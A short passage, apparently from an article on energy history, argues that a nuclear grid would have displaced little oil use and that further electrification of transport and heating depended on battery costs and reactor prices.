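The limit is much tighter for oil, which supplied only 6% of the world's electricity in the 2000s, according to Kharecha and Hansen. Most of the oil not used for electricity went into cars, lorries, ships, aircraft and the chemical industry. Even a fully nuclear grid would have left nearly all of this use in place.

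Going further would have required replacing engines, boilers and furnaces with electric equipment. This was practical for trains and home heating in the 1980s, but electric cars with a useful range needed better batteries, which became affordable only in the 2010s. Lang suggests that cheap nuclear electricity would have sped up the change, but his argument depends on reactors becoming far cheaper than they did. Electrification would also have raised demand for electricity, so the world would have needed still more reactors before it could close its coal plants.
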